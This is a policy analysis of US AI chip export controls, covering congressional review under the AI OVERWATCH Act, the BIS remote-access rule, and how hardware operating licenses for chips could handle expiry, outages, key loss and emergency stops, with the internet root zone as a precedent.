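The amendment replaced some of the review with an outright ban on chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, and set lower limits for chips first sold after January 1, 2026. These limits seem designed to ban Nvidia's Blackwell chips and leave the older H200 under review.

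The loss of the special rules matters because, without them, Senate leaders could decline to schedule a vote, or a minority could talk until the 30 days ran out. The rules in the introduced bill came from arms sales, where a Senate committee has ten days to report on a resolution before a supporter can move to take it away from the committee, and final debate lasts at most ten hours. The summer extension is also incomplete, because it makes Commerce wait 60 days but the clause on joint resolutions still gives Congress 30.

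The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A Senate version followed on April 30, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). But the defense bill that the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

As of December 4, 2026, the Act was not law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it, along with the Chip Security Act, in the final defense bill, which had not yet been released or voted on. Eastland describes a version that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. That description doesn't mention the 30-day review, so it was unclear whether the review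 was still in the bill.

### Fifty years of arms sales

Congress originally had a much stronger power over arms sales. Under a 1974 law, the two chambers could block a sale by passing a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down a similar power, the one-house legislative veto, ruling that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a measure and sending it to the president to sign or veto. Congress therefore changed the arms sales law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

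To block a sale, Congress needs the president to sign a law against something his own administration has proposed. If he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so 34 senators are enough to let the sale proceed.

The same fact sheet counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions against arms sales between 1975 and May 2022. Only one became law, a 1985 resolution that led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) concludes that Congress has never blocked a proposed sale through a joint resolution of disapproval.

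Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, over missiles for Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62 against it. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate sustained his veto with exactly the 34 votes he needed. In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for 22 arms transfers, mostly to Gulf states. Both chambers passed three resolutions against them, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

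Delays in Congress would be a greater problem for chip exports than for arms sales. Reagan proposed the missile sale on April 8, 1986, and Congress finished its first votes on the 29th day. He vetoed the measure on the 43rd day, and the override failed on the 58th. Congress can pass an ordinary law against an arms sale at any time before delivery, which may be years away. But Commerce could license a chip shipment on the 31st day, and the chips could be running in China before an override vote.

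Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Attaching the Act to that bill could help it become law, but a later resolution against one shipment of H200s would reach him separately, and he could veto it without losing that spending.

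Congressional review of arms sales has a better record when judged by lawmakers' influence. The State Department informally tells two committees about major sales before the official notice, and usually holds off if a member objects. In 1986, Reagan dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package even though he won the vote. In 2016, lawmakers objected to using American aid to finance F-16s for Pakistan. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired.

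A chip review could work the same way. An official who must certify in writing that a buyer won't help the Chinese military has a strong reason to visit the buyer's address first. The committees could also have asked about New Matrix's apparently empty building before the company was approved. But they would have had no chance to review Megaspeed's purchases unless officials had traced the Singapore company to a parent in China.

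Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes that Congress should have to pass a resolution to approve an arms sale, rather than to block one. Inaction would then block the sale, and the proposal fits *Chadha* because the approval would also be a law. But Commerce expected about 100 additional H200 applications a year, and Congress can't pass the roughly two laws a week needed to approve them all. The idea would suit larger decisions much better, such as whether to open a country to a new generation of chips.

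### When the agency goes further than the statute

Congress may also find that an agency has claimed a power Congress never granted. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to chips on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could use American computing power through foreign data centers. The bureau wanted to stop them from training advanced AI models that way.

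The rule requires a license when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 570 chips rated at 21,000 each. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

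The rule also covers chips that never move. If a data center in Malaysia begins renting enough of its installed chips to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" and requires a license. Data centers already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, questions whether the Export Control Reform Act authorizes all of these restrictions on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority.

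That bill would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment where its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it, but it hasn't become law. The remote-access language in the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act might give Commerce some of the authority it lacks.

The bureau can argue that the chips are controlled goods, that the law lets it regulate their transfer, and that a rule about shipments does little if the same buyer can rent the same chips nearby. But calling a new rental contract a transfer stretches the meaning of the word when the chips stay in the same building with the same owner.

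National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that companies that relied on earlier advice could now learn that they had been breaking the law for three years. A 2023 rule barred exports of these chips "for an entity" based in China, and the bureau now says that the rule already covered renting them out from third countries.

Operating licenses would be even harder to fit under the existing statute, because they would apply long after a sale, to chips that may never change hands or cross a border again. If a changed use counts as a transfer, a future administration might argue that it can require operating licenses for exported chips without asking Congress. A court might disagree, but by the time it ruled, chips with the lock built in would already be in customers' data centers.

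### Limits Congress can set before the first license

Congress can't review operating licenses one by one, because a 30-day review would take as long as a 30-day license lasts. Lawmakers would have to set their limits in the statute and vote only on changes to it.

The first limit is a list of permitted purposes. The statute could allow the issuer to withhold a license only if a chip is missing, runs unapproved firmware or serves a prohibited user. A trade dispute or a company's criticism of the agency would then not be lawful grounds. Lawmakers should specify whether the list covers remote customers, since the present law's failure to do so caused the November dispute. The signing system could require a stated reason for every refusal, though it couldn't verify that the reason was true.

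Congress can also cap how long a license lasts. Without a cap, an outgoing administration could sign ten-year licenses that its successor couldn't recall, because Petrie's design has no stop command. The designer could build the cap into the circuits by limiting how many operations one license can add. Lawmakers also need to set a minimum length, or an agency could keep a company it disliked on one-day licenses. Any temporary ban should end on a fixed date rather than when the agency submits a document.

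A right to appeal to a court must be expressly written into law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review. Appeals within the bureau go to its own head. A statute on operating licenses could grant that right and require short license extensions until the court ruled, except for chips that have gone missing.

The last limit is a ban on silent policy changes. Mast's amendment offers a useful model, since it requires published notice and 30 days' consultation for changes to the performance limits. For operating licenses, the signing device could enforce the delay by rejecting any policy that hadn't been in a public log for 30 days. The log would also show which rules applied on any past date, so an agency couldn't announce in 2026 that a ban had existed since 2023. Emergencies would need an exception, perhaps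 a signed restriction that takes effect at once and lapses after two weeks unless the agency publishes it.

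## What happens when a party refuses, delays or goes silent

A statute can limit the grounds for refusing an operating license, but a data center operator whose request goes unanswered has no refusal to appeal. The chips use up their allowance and stop, whether an official ignored the request to punish the company or a server crashed. Each party added to the renewal cycle makes a missed renewal more likely. If a renewal needs four parties and each is independently available 99 days out of 100, all four are available on only about 96 of those days.

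### When a license runs out

The designer has to decide what a chip does when its license expires. It can stop, slow down, or keep running and raise an alarm.

Petrie's chip lock stops a chip from working when a party refuses, delays or goes silent. This design favors whoever is most worried about forbidden computing, because a stolen chip soon becomes useless. It also gives leverage to any party that wants something from the chip's owner, since that party can harm the owner by doing nothing.

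Letting a chip keep running while it raises an alarm favors the owner. An inspector can follow up within days if the chip is in a known data center, but a smuggler can keep the chip offline so that nobody receives the alarm.

Slowing expired chips is a compromise between stopping them and letting them run at full speed. If they ran at a tenth of their normal speed, a bank could keep its most urgent services going, while a thief with 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a minimal mode like this, in which the chip would be throttled but no authority could revoke its remaining use. The right speed is hard to choose, because a high one leaves the authority with little control and a very low one is almost the same as stopping the chips.

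The best default depends on the customer. Chips sold to a buyer with little trust should stop working, but chips in a domestic data center that inspectors can visit could slow down instead, because the government has other ways to deal with the owner.

### A ten-day outage

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes the firmware design that preceded his chip lock. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

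Suppose a data center's chips run on 7-day licenses, and the device that holds the signing key fails for ten days. Each chip stops when its license expires, so it stands idle for three to ten days, depending on when it last renewed. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average is 6.5 days. For an H200 that costs $27,000 and lasts five years, each idle day costs about $15, not counting customers' losses.

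With 90-day licenses, only the one in nine chips with fewer than ten days left would stop. An operator that always renewed with at least ten days left would keep all its chips running.

But revocation slows down by the same amount. Someone who steals chips just after a renewal can use them for 90 days instead of seven. The last column of the table shows how much computing 10,000 stolen chips could do, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H200's rated speed.

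| License length | Lawful chips that stop | Value of the idle time | Longest use after revocation | Operations by 10,000 revoked chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | All | $960,000 | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | One in three | $250,000 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | One in nine | $82,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

Even a 90-day license is a bad deal for a thief who has to buy the chips first, because each hour of use costs about 20 times the normal amount. But an authority may care more about what somebody could build in that time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling on a training run. The thief could complete about a quarter of such a run under a 7-day license, just one under a 30-day license, and three under a 90-day license. The shorter license is therefore worth the outages it causes only if the authority fears a forbidden training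 run more than an interruption to lawful work.

A longer license doesn't help if the chip restarts. Petrie's chip lock resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that loses power on the second day of the outage stays off for the remaining eight, and a single power cut could stop the whole data center this way.

His firmware design handles this better, because a chip could store several licenses and open the next one after a restart, losing only the unused part of the previous one. But an owner who expected trouble with the regulator could stockpile licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. Chips that count cycles instead of days have a similar weakness, since an owner can leave them idle to save their allowance for later.

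### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut cables

Petrie also considers three failures outside the chip. The worst for lawful users is the loss of every copy of the signing key, which would permanently disable the chips because they accept no other key. He recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, certified signing devices and strict control of physical access. But each backup adds a risk of theft, so backing up shares of a key is safer than backing up whole copies.

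Petrie relies on shared signing and a separate key for each batch of chips to guard against key theft. If a million chips were divided into batches of 50,000, the theft of one key would still expose 5% of them permanently. In the firmware design, by contrast, an update could install a new public key, and rollback protection would stop owners from reinstalling older firmware that accepts the stolen key.

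The third failure is a break in communications. Petrie suggests making licenses last long enough, perhaps several days, for staff to find another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. The courier could carry all the data on a cheap memory stick. The ten million nonces for 10,000 chips would take up 160 megabytes at 16 bytes each, and the matching signatures about 640 megabytes at 64 bytes each.

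For sites deliberately cut off from outside networks, *Technical Options* suggests a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Licenses could come in without any risk of secrets leaving by the same path. This suits the firmware design, where a license names the chip and carries a serial number. It wouldn't be enough for the chip lock, which has to send out a nonce before it can receive a license.

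### Update deadlines

These precautions don't help when an authorizer has working keys and cables but won't sign. The flexHEG reports discuss this problem at length, because compulsory firmware updates would give their chips a second deadline. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a deadline of about one month for the first versions, while engineers are still finding bugs, and a longer one once the firmware is stable. The deadlines could become shorter again if AI developed too quickly for the rules.

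Operating licenses could enforce the same deadline. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version it works with, so an owner could ignore a new rule only until the current license ran out. With three-month licenses, an owner could therefore delay an urgent safety rule by up to three months.

A deadline gives power to everyone who must sign the next update. If three blocs must all sign and their talks fail, every chip locks. The report's most worrying case is a bloc that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut off its rivals' chips and keep using its own.

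Requiring fewer blocs to approve an extension of the current version would help, but each lower threshold has its own risk. If any one bloc can grant an extension, no bloc can block one to pressure the others. But a bloc could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers. If an extension requires two of the three blocs, two can threaten to deny one to the third.

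Having chips report which version they run would expose most secret extensions, although a government might claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. *International Security Applications* also suggests keeping each bloc's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research. A two-out-of-three rule with such a device seems the best of these options, because a bloc would need an ally to shut anyone off and couldn't secretly exempt itself.

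### Work that nobody can forbid

The flexHEG proposal also includes a baseline ruleset, which would let a chip without a license keep doing small-scale or pre-approved work. Petrie and colleagues would limit small-scale work to clusters about as large as a criminal could assemble from uncontrolled chips anyway. The chips would have to confirm that the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster.

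An entry on the list of approved workloads could be one AI model running with specified safeguards, or a widely used scientific simulation. If the list included most popular models, most chips that run finished models might not need an operating license. Their owners would apply for one only when they wanted to develop something new.

For a hospital or a bank, that would remove much of the fear of arbitrary shutdown. But each signature covers a particular workload. When the hospital's supplier retrains its diagnostic model, the new version needs a new signature, and a hostile authority can refuse it, leaving the hospital with its old model while its competitors adopt newer ones. The list does very little for a company whose business is training new models, and *International Security Applications* expects that major states wouldn't accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

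The permanence of the list also makes authorities less likely to use it. A careful official would approve few models, because nobody could withdraw an approval if a model's dangers were discovered long after its release. A careless official could undermine the whole system. If each state could approve workloads for itself, it could exempt itself from any international rule. The baseline also has to be nearly free of bugs from the start, and the flexHEG reports describe it as too difficult for early versions.

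The guarantee therefore protects well against somebody switching off an existing service, but poorly against somebody stopping a company from competing. Stronger protection means giving up some control. Owners could be allowed to decline updates, in which case the rules could in practice only become looser. Or the chips could be limited to verifying claims, with no forced updates, which Petrie and colleagues think is the best way to avoid chips that must keep contacting an authority. Under either option, nobody could use an update deadline to shut chips down, but owners could refuse a security fix as easily as an abusive rule.

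### The internet's root zone

For many years, until 2016, three parties shared control over changes to the internet's root zone file. The file is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ca, and computers use it to find the servers for each one. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, processed requests for changes. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, authorized them. Verisign, a company, then edited and published the file.

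Verisign was supposed to wait for the agency's approval, which involved little scrutiny. According to a slide deck from NTIA (2014), officials asked whether ICANN had sent the request securely, included the standard information, certified that it had followed its own procedures, and asked for authorization. They did not judge the request's content. In November 2014 the agency received 99 requests of all kinds and reported answering each within 24 hours.

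Congress's audit office, GAO, reached much the same view in *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), which found that NTIA exercised no policy judgment over changes. NTIA described its own role as "limited and clerical" in its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016), but by then it was trying to give the role up, so it had a reason to make it sound small. GAO also noted that NTIA had described itself as an "accountability backstop" and a "safety net".

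The government's power over ICANN came from its contracts and the threat of replacement, because the individual approvals only checked paperwork. IP-Watch's *US Will Not Give Up Oversight of Internet Domain Name Root Zone* (2008) pointed out that ICANN managed the root zone only as a contractor and could lose the job. CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone* quotes the agency's acting head as saying the department had no plans to hand over management of the file. Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* adds that the contract arguably gave the United States more influence than any other government.

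The contract expired on October 1, 2016. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) explains that the only technical change to operations was removing the agency's approval step, a change ICANN and Verisign had tested for 90 days on a parallel system. The transition exchanged the agency's oversight for agreed service levels, a way for customers to replace the operator, and a standing panel of legal and technical experts to review disputes. The internet community also gained the power to challenge ICANN's board and enforce the result in court. A chip regulator that only checks that the chipmaker has filled in its forms would be wise to make the same exchange, because requiring its approval can stall a renewal without making it much safer.

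If the agency had gone silent before 2016, the old file would have stayed in use, so existing websites would have kept working while new domains waited. Chips with expiring licenses would instead stop working if nobody renewed the licenses.

The digital signatures that protect the root zone from forgery do expire, however. The main signing key is kept in secure devices at two American sites. Several trusted people from outside ICANN normally meet about four times a year to help unlock it and sign the working keys for the next quarter. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed just before one of these meetings. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the signing took place a few days late. Internet users were unaffected because the existing signatures were still valid for weeks.

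In April 2020, the pandemic kept most participants from traveling to ICANN's signing ceremony. A small staff held it while others followed by video, and they signed enough material for nine months instead of three. This left a larger stock of advance signatures to guard, but ICANN did not have to meet again that year. Chip licensing could similarly renew licenses well before they expire and allow longer ones during a declared emergency.

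### Who answers for an idle chip

When a lawful data center shuts down, it may be hard to tell who caused it, because under the signed-policy design each party might be telling the truth as it knows it. The operator can say it sent its request on time. The chipmaker can say the request arrived without a valid result from the auditor. The auditor can say the chips never responded, and the regulator can say its policy allowed the renewal.

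Signed receipts would settle most of these disputes. Each party would acknowledge what it received and when, and keep the next party's receipt for whatever it passed on. The failure then lies with the last party that acknowledged the request but can't show that it passed the request on. A refusal should name the policy term that the chips failed to meet and give the evidence.

Each step also needs a deadline. If the auditor and the chipmaker had twelve hours each, a renewal would take at most a day, which is the limit NTIA reported for its approvals. If a deadline passed without a reasoned refusal, the signing module could automatically issue a three-day extension, except for chips already listed as missing. The policy should allow only a few of these extensions, or a thief could keep stolen chips running by attacking the auditor's servers. If the signing module fails, it can't issue extensions,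 and users have only the time left on their licenses.

Appeals have to be quick, so a standing panel like ICANN's could hear disputes over technical facts during the extension and leave questions of law to a court. The signing module should accept the panel's signed order as grounds for a license. Otherwise the data center could win its appeal and still have 10,000 idle chips while it waited for the losing party to act.

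Those chips lose about $148,000 in value each day. A statute could set a fixed payment for each day a chip sits idle and charge it to the party that missed its deadline, without requiring proof of carelessness. Congress would have to consent to such claims against the government, which is otherwise immune. The law should also penalize approvals given without evidence, because an auditor charged only for wrongful stops will soon approve every chip it is unsure about.

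### Who should hold emergency powers

Petrie suggests that regulators could hold back licenses more broadly if somebody detected very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system. But this would not stop chips quickly, because they would keep running until their licenses expired. With 7-day licenses and evenly spread renewals, half would still be working after three and a half days. To stop them faster, a regulator would have to keep everyone on shorter licenses all year. It makes more sense to order known data centers to shut down at once and rely on expiry for owners who disobey.

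The regulator should be able to start an emergency stop alone, because waiting for agreement could defeat the stop's purpose. The stop should apply to a whole class of chips or work, which makes it harder to use against one company. License renewals should resume after seven days unless a court or another body outside the executive branch confirms the order. With 7-day licenses, most users would then lose a few days of computing if the order was unjustified. Baseline work should continue throughout on chips that support it.

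In the opposite emergency, lawful chips need to keep running when the regulator or the chipmaker can't or won't act. Someone else, such as a court-appointed custodian, should hold a reserve key for this purpose. The custodian could keep only chips on the last valid list running, for perhaps ten days, and would have to publish each use of the key. For chips with keys in their circuits, the designer would need to wire in the custodian's public key before manufacture, so lawmakers can't wait for the first outage to decide on a custodian.

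An emergency stop that one state could impose on a rival's chips would be a weapon. Each government should be able to stop only the chips on its own territory, and its rivals should be able to verify that it has stopped them.
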